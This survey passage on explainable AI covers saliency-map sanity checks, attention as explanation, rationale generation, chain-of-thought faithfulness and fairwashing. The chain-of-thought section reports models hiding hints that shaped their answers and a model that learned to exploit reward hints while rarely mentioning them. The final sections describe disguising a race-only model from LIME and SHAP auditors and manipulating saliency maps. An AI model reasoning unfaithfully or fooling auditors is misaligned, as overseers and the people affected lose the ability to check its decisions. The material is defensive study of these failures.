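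They therefore retrained the network every time. They ranked the pixels in every training and test image by a method's scores, removed the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent, and trained five new networks on the result. Deleting the pixels that a good method ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than deleting random pixels. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random. Classic SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages, but two variants, one that squares the scores before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

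Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the map was meant to explain the original network, not the new ones. Suppose a network recognizes huskies by the left ear, and the map correctly highlights that ear. If someone deletes the left ear from every picture, a new network can learn to use the right ear, and accuracy barely falls. Hooker and colleagues knew about this problem and removed pixels in stages partly to find the point where no such substitutes remain. The test is better at showing which pixels carry information than which ones a particular network used.

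The shape of the deleted area also affects the result. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each bird photograph without using a model to choose the pixels. A retrained network was right 71 percent of the time when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28 percent when they formed one random rectangle. This gives an advantage to blurry maps, which mark solid areas. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the map's result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Although some of those improvements were small, they make a higher rank on this benchmark weak evidence of a better explanation.

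### Disputes over the randomization test

Adebayo and colleagues' tests attracted similar scrutiny. According to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Sundararajan and Taly, who had helped invent Integrated Gradients, objected early on that their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attribution scores. Adebayo and colleagues had reported the same difference between measures in the original paper, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which measure should count.

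Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a map for a random network and a correct map for a trained one will both highlight the digit and look alike, even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the model.

They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, each picture combined two photographs, say an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed. Its map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network.

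This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But for ordinary photographs of a single object, its maps still look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, although the difference between one highlighted photograph and two is easy to see. Yona and Greenfeld agreed with Adebayo and colleagues that nobody should use a method that doesn't depend on the model. They objected that the test, done properly, may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

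In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested saliency methods on object detectors, which find and label several things in a picture. They found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. Guided Backpropagation did badly on an older detector and well on a newer one. The newer detector contains no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation had no negative values to discard and behaved like the plain gradient.

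Binder and colleagues made a more damaging point about the scoring. A method scores well when its output changes a lot, so one that returned a new image of random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks are known to be very noisy, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

The test also assumes that randomizing a network's top layers makes it a thoroughly different network, which may not be true. The lower layers still don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged, and randomizing that layer may barely affect the output. Guided Backpropagation even did better than the gradient methods when Binder and colleagues covered high-scoring regions with blurred patches and measured how far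 the prediction fell. Several of them had invented another method that does poorly under randomization, but that doesn't affect the argument about noise. They concluded that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test with two new versions. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which made the gradient methods look worse and slightly narrowed the gap between methods. The other randomizes the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more disordered, as it should if the map reflects the network. No method did best on every dataset and network.

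Failing the original test is therefore informative, at least for the kind of image used, because a map that stays the same when all the weights are randomized can't reflect what they encode. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program that colored pixels according to a checksum of the weights would also pass, though it would explain nothing. Developers of new methods sometimes claim more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its maps before and after randomization, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees." *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time, and concluded more cautiously that its maps depended heavily on the model.

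### Is attention an explanation?

Many neural networks that process text use attention, which gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. The network bases its prediction on a weighted average of its internal descriptions of the words. These weights seemed to explain the prediction without a separate explanation method. Papers often displayed them as a heat map over the sentence and described the highlighted words as the ones that mattered.

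Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with how much deleting a word changed the prediction. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and frequently found them. For one scathing film review, the network had put its attention on the word "waste". Moving the attention to words that don't describe the film left the predicted probability of a negative review unchanged.

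Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They set attention weights to zero, largest first, until the model changed its decision. They often had to zero a large share of the weights, and ranking the words by gradients instead often changed the decision with fewer. They considered attention only a noisy guide to importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had shown only that other explanations existed. A model may have several ways to reach a prediction, and an account of the one it used is still an explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each review, so no trained network had produced them and perhaps none would.

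They therefore trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They partly succeeded, but the attention differed less than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested it could. Next, they gave the original weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. This network usually did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, and much worse with the adversarial weights, so the original weights had captured real information about the words. On some datasets, though, a network with equal weights for every word did about as well as one with attention, so the attention weights could explain little there.

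Much of the dispute was about whether an explanation has to be unique. Suppose a model rates people as high risk if they have either five prior arrests or a failed drug test, and a defendant has both. The five arrests are a true explanation of the rating, even though the failed drug test alone would have been enough. If Jain and Wallace had argued only that another explanation was available, Wiegreffe and Pinter would have answered them.

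Attention weights would mislead readers even if they were unique. The networks in these experiments read the whole sentence before assigning weights, so the description of each word also contains information about its neighbors. In an invented example, the descriptions of "what", "a" and "waste" contribute −2.9, −3.0 and −3.1 to a review's score, because all three contain information about "waste". With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the total is −3.07, which corresponds to a 4 percent chance that the review is positive. Moving most of the weight to "what" gives −2.93, or 5 percent. The weights correctly describe a step in the calculation, but readers of a heat map mistake a large weight on the position of "what" for evidence that the word itself matters to the prediction.

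### Methods that disagree

Different explanation methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had noticed that LIME and SHAP were often inconsistent, and Krishna, Han and colleagues studied the problem systematically in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed 25 data scientists about what they counted as disagreement and turned the answers into measures, such as the share of top features that two methods have in common and the share that also have the same sign. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on tabular, text and image data, and found frequent disagreement.

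The invented refused-loan example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. In it, SHAP compares the applicant with the average applicant, while gradient times input in effect compares her with someone whose entries are all zero.

| Feature | SHAP | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −6 | −12 |
| Monthly income | −4 | +28 |
| Years in current job | −3 | +1 |
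| Existing debt | +2 | −6 |
| Loan requested | +2 | −12 |

The methods share two of their top three features, but only missed payments has the same sign in both. Both columns are correct about her income of $2,800 a month, which counts against her when compared with the average applicant's income and is the strongest point in her favor when compared with zero.

So checking whether two methods agree doesn't show whether they are faithful. Disagreement is still a practical problem because people rarely know which question each method answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations, most either used rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best, or didn't know what to do. A lender that wanted to play down a particular feature could choose whichever method did so.

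### Randomized tests of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have since applied randomization to sparse autoencoders, which try to split a language model's internal activity into features that people can understand. At each word, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder learns to approximate it as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large collection:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

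Most of the z's are zero at any given word. Ideally, each direction d stands for one concept, such as legal terminology. To check this, researchers show a language model texts that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the feature scores well if the predictions are right.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with random weights and scored how interpretable the features were. In the larger models, the scores were often similar to those for the trained versions. The scores were much closer to chance when each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

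That comparison suggests that a random network scrambles the word "Tuesday" in a fairly consistent way, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to it. The feature is easy to describe and gets a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts should, while features in random models mostly responded to only one or a few. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that autoencoders find something real in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing real there.

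Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. One baseline fixed the directions at random values, and another fixed at random the part that decides when each feature is active. A looser one let the directions learn, but kept each within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The scores they emphasize look nearly equal:

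| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

But the reconstruction and editing scores come from the loosest baseline, and 37 degrees still allows a fair amount of learning. The stricter baselines reached only about 0.6 on both measures. When the researchers held the part that activates the features fixed, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. So most of these measures detect a fully random component, even if they miss a partly random one.

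The result for detecting concepts is harder to dismiss. In one comparison, an autoencoder with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Guessing would score 0.50. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, a few are likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, whereas the true features in a real language model are unknown. Three of four popular autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures and not of autoencoders in general, and suggest that a new design would be more convincing if it clearly beat their random baselines.

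## Generated reasons in plain language, 2016 to 2021

A heat map shows which words or pixels mattered, but readers have to work out why. With a written reason they don't have to, and from 2016 on, several groups built neural networks that gave one with each prediction. Most of these groups collected sentences that people had written and trained a network to reproduce them word by word.

Training a network to imitate human reasons rewards plausibility and can work against faithfulness. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as negative because it mentions Sylvester Stallone, whose films got bad reviews in the training data, but the human reason supplied for this review is "the acting was terrible". Training penalizes the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the human reason. If the network gives "the acting was terrible" a probability of 0.01 and "it mentions Stallone"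 0.9, the penalty is 4.6. Swapping the two probabilities reduces the penalty to 0.1. The network's reasons then sound better, but the classifier still relies on the mention of Stallone.

### Selecting words from the input

Lei and colleagues avoided this problem by using no human reasons in training. Their beer-review system, in which one network predicts the rating from the words that another selects, learns by minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty on the selection:

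penalty = λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

They set λ₂ to twice λ₁. A six-word phrase in the middle of a review has two switches, so its penalty is 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 10λ₁. Six scattered words have twelve switches and a penalty of 30λ₁. The penalty therefore favors phrases, which people can read.

For ratings of appearance, the system selected 14 percent of the words. Its agreement with the annotators was 96 percent, compared with 81 percent for attention weights and 38 percent for a simple classifier based on words and word pairs. This agreement is evidence that the selected words are plausible reasons for the rating. The argument that they are also faithful rests on the system's design, because the predicting network receives only the selected words.

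That guarantee has a gap because the two networks train together and could develop a code. The selecting network reads the whole review, so it might pick a comma from every good review and a period from every bad one, and the predicting network would learn to predict ratings from the punctuation. The selection would be short and sufficient to predict the rating without explaining it.

Training the two together is also difficult, because a review of 145 words, about the average length, has more than 10⁴³ possible selections and the system can only learn from samples of them. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes this difficulty and divides the task. An ordinary classifier's feature scores determine which words to keep, and a separate classifier then learns from those words only, which makes a shared code less likely.

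Some reasons don't appear in the input. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". "They" means the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, but no selection of words from the sentence expresses that reason.

### Bird species and a video game frog

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which describe how a network reached its answer, from justifications, which describe how the picture fits that answer. For a picture labeled as a western grebe, an introspective explanation might say that "filter 2 has a high activation", while a justification might say that the bird has red eyes. They chose to generate justifications, which they thought would be more useful to nonexperts.

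Their system first predicts a bird's species from a picture, then writes a sentence based on both. Training rewards sentences that resemble human descriptions of the picture and that let another network identify the species. The people who wrote those descriptions had not been asked to explain a classification.

The predicted species strongly affects the sentence. When the researchers labeled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, the system described it as having a red belly and a blue head. They also asked two experienced bird watchers to rank the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 pictures. The full version ranked best, averaging 2.78. A version that received only the species name, not the picture, came second at 2.92, so the bird watchers ranked stock descriptions of the species almost as highly.

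*Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) added a check that each phrase matches some part of the picture. This check should catch the swallow's red belly, but it can't show whether a red eye that really is in the picture affected the classification.

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposed explaining a machine's behavior "as if a human had performed the behavior", without claiming to describe the computation behind it, and called this AI rationalization. (Research on fairwashing also uses the word, but for explanations that make an unfair model look fair.) Upol Ehsan and his coauthors argued that people often don't know the real causes of what they do and make up plausible reasons when pressed, and that others still learn something from those reasons.

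Their program plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, and the researchers used their remarks to build a grammar that could produce many similar sentences. A translation network then learned to turn the state of the game and the frog's move into a sentence. Depending on the map, it produced the right kind of sentence 69 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 percent for always choosing the most common kind. In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. They were more satisfied with the robot that gave reasons than with the one that only announced its moves or the one that displayed numbers.

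For *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), the researchers recorded 60 players and trained two versions of the rationale generator. One received only the seven-by-seven squares around the frog, about as much as a program needs to play well, and the other received the whole board. When people compared the two, 48 had more confidence in the agent with the whole-board reasons and 15 in the other. But if a program used only the small window, the whole-board reasons could mention trucks that had no effect on its move. The moves in the videos came from human players, so the participants' confidence can't have come from insight into a program. By then, the researchers had replaced "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the old word suggested making excuses.

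### Whether the reason comes before or after the answer

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected human-written reasons why the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, for about 570,000 pairs. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the reason given is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed".

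The researchers tried two models, which produce the label and the reason in opposite orders. In the predict-then-explain model, a classifier chooses the label and another part of the network writes a reason for it. In the explain-then-predict model, one network writes a reason, and a second network chooses the label from that reason alone. The researchers graded the reasons for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

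| | Predict, then explain | Explain, then predict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 83.96% | 81.71% |
| Correct reasons | 34.68% | 64.27% |

Explaining before predicting doesn't account for all of the improvement in the reasons. The researchers chose the first model based only on the accuracy of its labels, and only the second model used attention. Without attention, explain-then-predict got 49.8 percent of the reasons right. The usual automatic score, which counts phrases shared with human reasons, didn't reveal the first model's errors. The model scored 22.4, almost the same as people compared with one another (22.5), even though about two-thirds of its reasons were wrong.

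In the explain-then-predict model, the reason must influence the label because the second network receives nothing else. But it may do this merely by revealing the label through its wording. A network that read only the human reasons could predict the correct label 96.83 percent of the time, partly because people use stock phrases such as "just because X doesn't mean Y" for unrelated sentences. The first network could therefore choose a label by some shortcut and pass it on through its choice of phrase, much as with the punctuation code.

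*Explain Yourself!* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, a dataset of reasons for answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In the paper's main design, a language model writes a reason, and a classifier then receives the question and the reason. This raised accuracy on the development questions from 63.8 to 72.6 percent. When the researchers replaced 50 reasons with misleading ones, accuracy on those questions fell from 60 to 30 percent, which is good evidence that the reasons affected the answers.

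But a classifier that also receives the question can answer without using the reason. On a harder version of the test, with five choices instead of three, accuracy was 55.7 percent with the reasons and 56.7 percent without them. Asked where to keep spare linens near your socks, the system wrote "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens" and then chose a different answer.

Rajani and colleagues also trained a version that received the answer before writing the reason, and they too called this rationalization. Its reasons often matched the main version's or differed only in word order. With either version, people who saw a reason without the question guessed the system's answer 42 percent of the time. So readers can't tell from the text whether a reason was written before or after the answer.

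Narang and colleagues used a single network for everything. WT5, their version of a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, writes the answer and the reason as one string, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The designs differ in what they let the reason influence:

| Design | Can the reason influence the answer? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Select words, then predict | Yes, the predictor receives only those words | Beer reviews |
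| Explain, then predict | Yes, but a predictor that also receives the question may ignore the reason | e-SNLI's second model, CoS-E |
| Predict, then explain with a separate network | No | Birds, Frogger |
| One jointly trained network, answer first | Only during training, by changing weights that both tasks share | WT5, e-SNLI's first model |

Paid raters looked at 100 examples from each dataset and decided whether WT5's reason supported the answer. For e-SNLI, they approved 90 percent of WT5's reasons and 78 percent of the human ones. For CoS-E, they approved only 30 percent of WT5's reasons and 16 percent of the human ones, which reflects badly on the dataset. For a question about what you fill with ink, one worker had explained the answer "printer" with the words "health complications".

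Narang and colleagues described these results as human or superhuman performance at explaining. They also admitted that the network could "just make up" a reasonable-sounding explanation. Their raters could not detect this because they did not know how the network had reached its answers.

### Taking people out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg reject this kind of evidence in their 2020 paper on faithfulness. They argue that researchers should not measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation is good, or by comparing it with one that a person wrote. If a rater prefers "the acting was terrible" to "it mentions Stallone", that preference reflects what people expect a film critic to say. They also argue that a model that supposedly explains itself by design needs the same tests as any other method, and the possible punctuation code illustrates why.

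They also identified assumptions behind the existing tests. Tests that compare explanations for similar inputs assume that a model reasons similarly about them if and only if it gives similar answers. Tests that delete important words assume that some words matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. The independence assumption fails if, for example, a model reacts to "not" and "bad" only in combination.

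Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to have a graded measure of how faithful a method is. A method might be faithful enough for one task but not another, or only for some inputs. A system that writes reasons for film reviews could be faithful on plain reviews but not on sarcastic ones, and knowing this would be more useful than knowing only that it had failed. They left the scale for others to develop.

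### Contradictions and giveaways

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tested the explain-then-predict model from e-SNLI by looking for contradictions among its written reasons. They trained a second network to work backward from a reason to a sentence that might produce it. They then took a reason the model had generated, reversed it, for instance by deleting "not" or switching to the stock phrase for another label, and fed the reversed reason to the second network. Finally, they gave the resulting sentence to the original model and checked whether it generated the reversed reason.

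For a picture caption about a snowboarder in midair, the model accepted the sentence "A guy is outside in the snow", with the reason "Snowboarding is done outside". When the sentence was changed to "The guy is outside", its output was "contradiction", with the reason "Snowboarding is not done outside".

Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 540 distinct contradictions. The researchers checked 100 of them and judged that 82 came from realistic sentences, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or one for every 22 test pairs. The method was simple and counted only exact matches, so there were probably more. However, the researchers found none when they looked through examples by hand, and a user might not come across one either.

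As Camburu and colleagues point out, a contradiction doesn't prove that a reason is unfaithful. The reason may accurately reflect faulty reasoning by the model. That is quite likely here, since this model's label depends only on its reason. In that case, a developer could use the snowboarding mistake to see what had gone wrong.

Another test of reasons is whether they improve simulatability, an observer's ability to predict the model's answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a reason can do this trivially by giving away the answer. Using a language model as the observer, they estimated that about 85 percent of the human-written reasons in CoS-E and 97 percent of those in e-SNLI did so.

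They therefore measured the observer's improvement separately for reasons that give away the answer and reasons that don't, and averaged the two. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| | Questions | Predicted from the question alone | Predicted from question and reason | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason gives away the answer | 80 | 48 | 76 | +0.35 |
| Reason does not | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
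| All | 100 | 60 | 86 | +0.26 |

The adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.125, less than half the overall gain. Most of the apparent benefit came from reasons that gave away the answer, and the other reasons misled the observer.

Hase and colleagues' score is better than comparing a model's reasons with human ones. If the right answer is A and the model picks B, a comparison with human text rewards a reason that argues for A, while their score rewards one that points to B.

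But their results show why the score shouldn't be used as a measure of faithfulness. Models that wrote reasons to fit a given answer scored higher than models that wrote reasons without one. The best design generated a reason for every possible answer, then used a classifier to choose, and it scored nearly as high as people. A text written to support an answer can help predict that answer without describing how the model reached it.

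Sarah Wiegreffe, Ana Marasović and Noah Smith looked for a closer connection between a model's labels and its reasons in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, published in 2021. They found that separate explain-then-predict networks worked less well than joint models on tasks like e-SNLI and CoS-E, so they studied joint models. They argued that if the same computation produces the label and the reason, both should respond to the same changes.

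In one test, they added more and more random noise to the network's representation of the input and checked whether labels and reasons got worse at about the same point. In the other, they used gradients to find the words that mattered most to the label and checked whether those words also mattered to the reason. The joint models did well enough on both tests that the researchers saw potential for them to generate faithful reasons.

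They considered such a connection necessary for faithfulness but did not claim it was sufficient. Noise in the input can disrupt the label and the reason at the same points even if the two are unconnected. The Stallone classifier might therefore pass the noise test, since noise would garble both the actor's name and the remark about the acting. The word test is more likely to expose it, because removing the name would change the label but not the reason.

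### The case for reasons that merely help

Ehsan and his colleague Mark Riedl have defended reasons that don't reveal the system's computation. Riedl recalled watching DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in 2016, while commentators discussed what the program was seeing and thinking. "That wasn't how AlphaGo worked," he said in MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), but he felt the commentary was essential to understanding the match. Ehsan added that an explanation should also make users reflect, whether or not they agree with the machine.

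The commentary helped because it was about the game. A player can check a statement like "A truck is coming from the left" against the board. A student of birds can learn from a sentence about red eyes even if the classifier relied on the water in the background. This is a good defense of generated reasons for people who want to know about the world and can verify what they read.

A rationalization doesn't help someone who wants to know about the model. A fluent paragraph about Glenn Rodríguez's criminal history would not have led him to question 19. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that rationalizations might need to be supplemented when users require more accurate explanations. They also wondered how inaccurate rationalizations could become before people lost confidence in the machine. If people stay confident even when rationalizations are very inaccurate, their confidence gives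 them little protection. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell a rationalization from an explanation based on the real decision process, so developers would at least have to label rationalizations.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

Today's language models often write a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to an answer. This is explain-then-predict within a single network. As in CoS-E, the model still has access to the question when it answers, so the answer need not depend on the steps it wrote.

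Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave the models a few worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), followed by a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A), but their written reasoning discussed the subject of the question and did not mention the pattern. Across 13 tasks, cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

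Those models answered after a few sentences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to a question, such as an answer that a professor supposedly favored, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

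Researchers trained a model in settings where following a hint earned a reward even if the answer was wrong. The model learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most of the settings it mentioned them in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

Researchers disagree about what such omissions prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, from 2026, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion prompts a model to reconsider option B, and the model then finds a sound argument for B. The argument it writes down may well be what settled the answer, so the text is incomplete but not false. This is a fair reply if someone wants to check the argument, but the text still doesn't show an auditor whether the model defers to professors.

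The measured rate also depends on which classifier researchers use to count acknowledged hints, a problem that another 2026 paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, raises. If a model writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out myself" and then answers B, one classifier may count the hint as acknowledged and another may not. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that faithfulness also changes with the placement and form of cues in the prompt about what the user would like to hear.

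Researchers can interfere with the reasoning instead of looking for omissions, as Rajani and colleagues did with their 50 misleading reasons. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) proposes a test based on intervention. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares two kinds of faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness is whether the answer depends on the written steps, which researchers can test by editing them. Parametric faithfulness is whether the steps reflect what the model has stored in its weights, which researchers can test by making the model unlearn a step. Both tests are hard to interpret. For example, if the answer stays the same after a step is corrupted, the model may not have used that step, or it may have corrected the error.

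The companies that build these models have not agreed on a test either. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind does not report it systematically in its safety framework reports, though it has studied it in separate research. A common test is feasible, since outside researchers have already evaluated 18 leading models together.

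The same paper lists several ways reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may rationalize an answer it has already reached, the text may support the computation without revealing it, or the text may carry a hidden code, as the beer-review networks could have done with punctuation. It adds that developers could check whether the last stages of training made the written reasoning less faithful by comparing it before and after them.

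## Manipulated explanations and fairwashing

An explanation of a model's output can be false without anyone intending it. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups of researchers tested how a dishonest developer could falsify explanations deliberately. They produced racist models that seemed to ignore race, and saliency maps that highlighted the wrong object.

### A race-only model that seems to ignore race

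Slack and colleagues imagined a company that wants to sell a biased model for decisions about parole, bail or credit. Regulators can't see inside the model, but they can send it any input and will use LIME or SHAP to look for bias. The company knows this and has data similar to the cases the model will decide.

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP send to a model often don't look like real people. LIME's random noise can give a defendant 2.4 prior arrests and a race halfway between the codes for black and white. SHAP's copies are less absurd but still unusual. When Slack and colleagues plotted real COMPAS records with LIME's copies, the two were easy to tell apart. A model can therefore treat the copies differently from real people, and the explanation will describe how it treats the copies.

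Their COMPAS model used race alone, rating every black defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. After they disguised it, an irrelevant feature replaced race as the top-ranked feature in 100 percent of the LIME explanations for held-out defendants. In one of these explanations, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero. Race no longer ranked first in 84 percent of the SHAP explanations. The disguised model still discriminated against real people. The version built to mislead users of LIME matched the original model's ratings in every held-out case, and the version for SHAP did so in 91 percent.

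SHAP was somewhat harder to mislead because its scores must add up, which tends to spread credit over several features. When the researchers used two irrelevant features, race lost its top place in only 67 percent of cases. A disguise designed for LIME also didn't work against SHAP, so regulators gain some protection by not announcing which method they will use. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* (2025), mostly with the original code, and got nearly identical results.

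A regulator could have exposed this model without any explanation method, by counting how many black and white defendants it rated high-risk. The disguise doesn't change the model's decisions about real people, so it works only against someone who relies on the explanation instead of checking those decisions.

### Saliency maps that point to the wrong thing

Explanations of images were just as easy to change. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 photographs too slightly for people to notice. The network gave every photograph the same label as before, with about the same confidence, but the saliency maps changed greatly. For a picture of a trailer truck, the researchers moved the bright area of the map to a cloud above the truck. They also tested a method that explains a prediction by finding the training images that influenced it most.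 For a picture of a sunflower, the method found sunflowers before the alteration and roses afterwards.

For example, suppose a toy network's score is the larger of two pixel values. If the pixels are 0.51 and 0.50, the score is 0.51 and the gradient attributes it entirely to the first pixel. Swapping the two values leaves the score unchanged but shifts the attribution entirely to the second pixel. Deep networks have many points like this where the gradient changes abruptly, and images have many pixels to adjust.

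A gradient map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one, and that sensitivity changes abruptly between them, so Ghorbani and colleagues didn't conclude that saliency methods were broken. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it wouldn't help a doctor who used the map to decide where to take a biopsy. The map might mislead the doctor even without a deliberate attack. With random noise alone, the original and altered maps shared, on average, less than 30 percent of their 1,000 most important pixels.

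In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues published *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. According to Slack and colleagues, the paper showed that saliency maps can be changed arbitrarily with alterations that people can't see.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the saliency maps by changing the network's weights rather than the pictures. In some of their networks, the maps always highlighted the edge of the picture, wherever the object was. In others, the map for "elephant" highlighted a fire truck in the same picture. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percent, or about 1 percent when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. This is possible because a large network can make almost the same predictions with many different sets of weights, even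 though the maps differ.

An altered network gives misleading maps even for unaltered pictures. Heo and colleagues found that the effect held across the whole validation set, and that a network altered to mislead users of one explanation method often misled users of others. GradCAM was affected even though it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, so passing that test does not protect a method from manipulation by a developer who controls the weights.

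Heo and colleagues also trained a network to predict income, and an explanation of it gave high importance to race and sex. After they adjusted the network, both features appeared unimportant in the explanation, and accuracy barely changed. They present this as hidden bias, which is plausible, but similar accuracy doesn't prove that the adjusted network still relied on race and sex.

Christopher Anders and colleagues published another attack in 2020. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) lists it among the ways to produce misleading explanations.

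### A fairer account of an unfair model

A company can also leave its black box untouched and mislead people with the surrogate model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In their main scenario, a group of people complain that a model has treated them unfairly. The company responds with a short list of rules that supposedly shows how the model decides, but it picks a list that is fairer than the model.

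The researchers measured the rule list's fidelity on the people who complained, and its unfairness, which is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the answer is yes:

unfairness = | P(yes | first group) − P(yes | second group) |

They tried this on census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on ProPublica's data, where it predicts reoffending.

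| Data | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the rule list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, by sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

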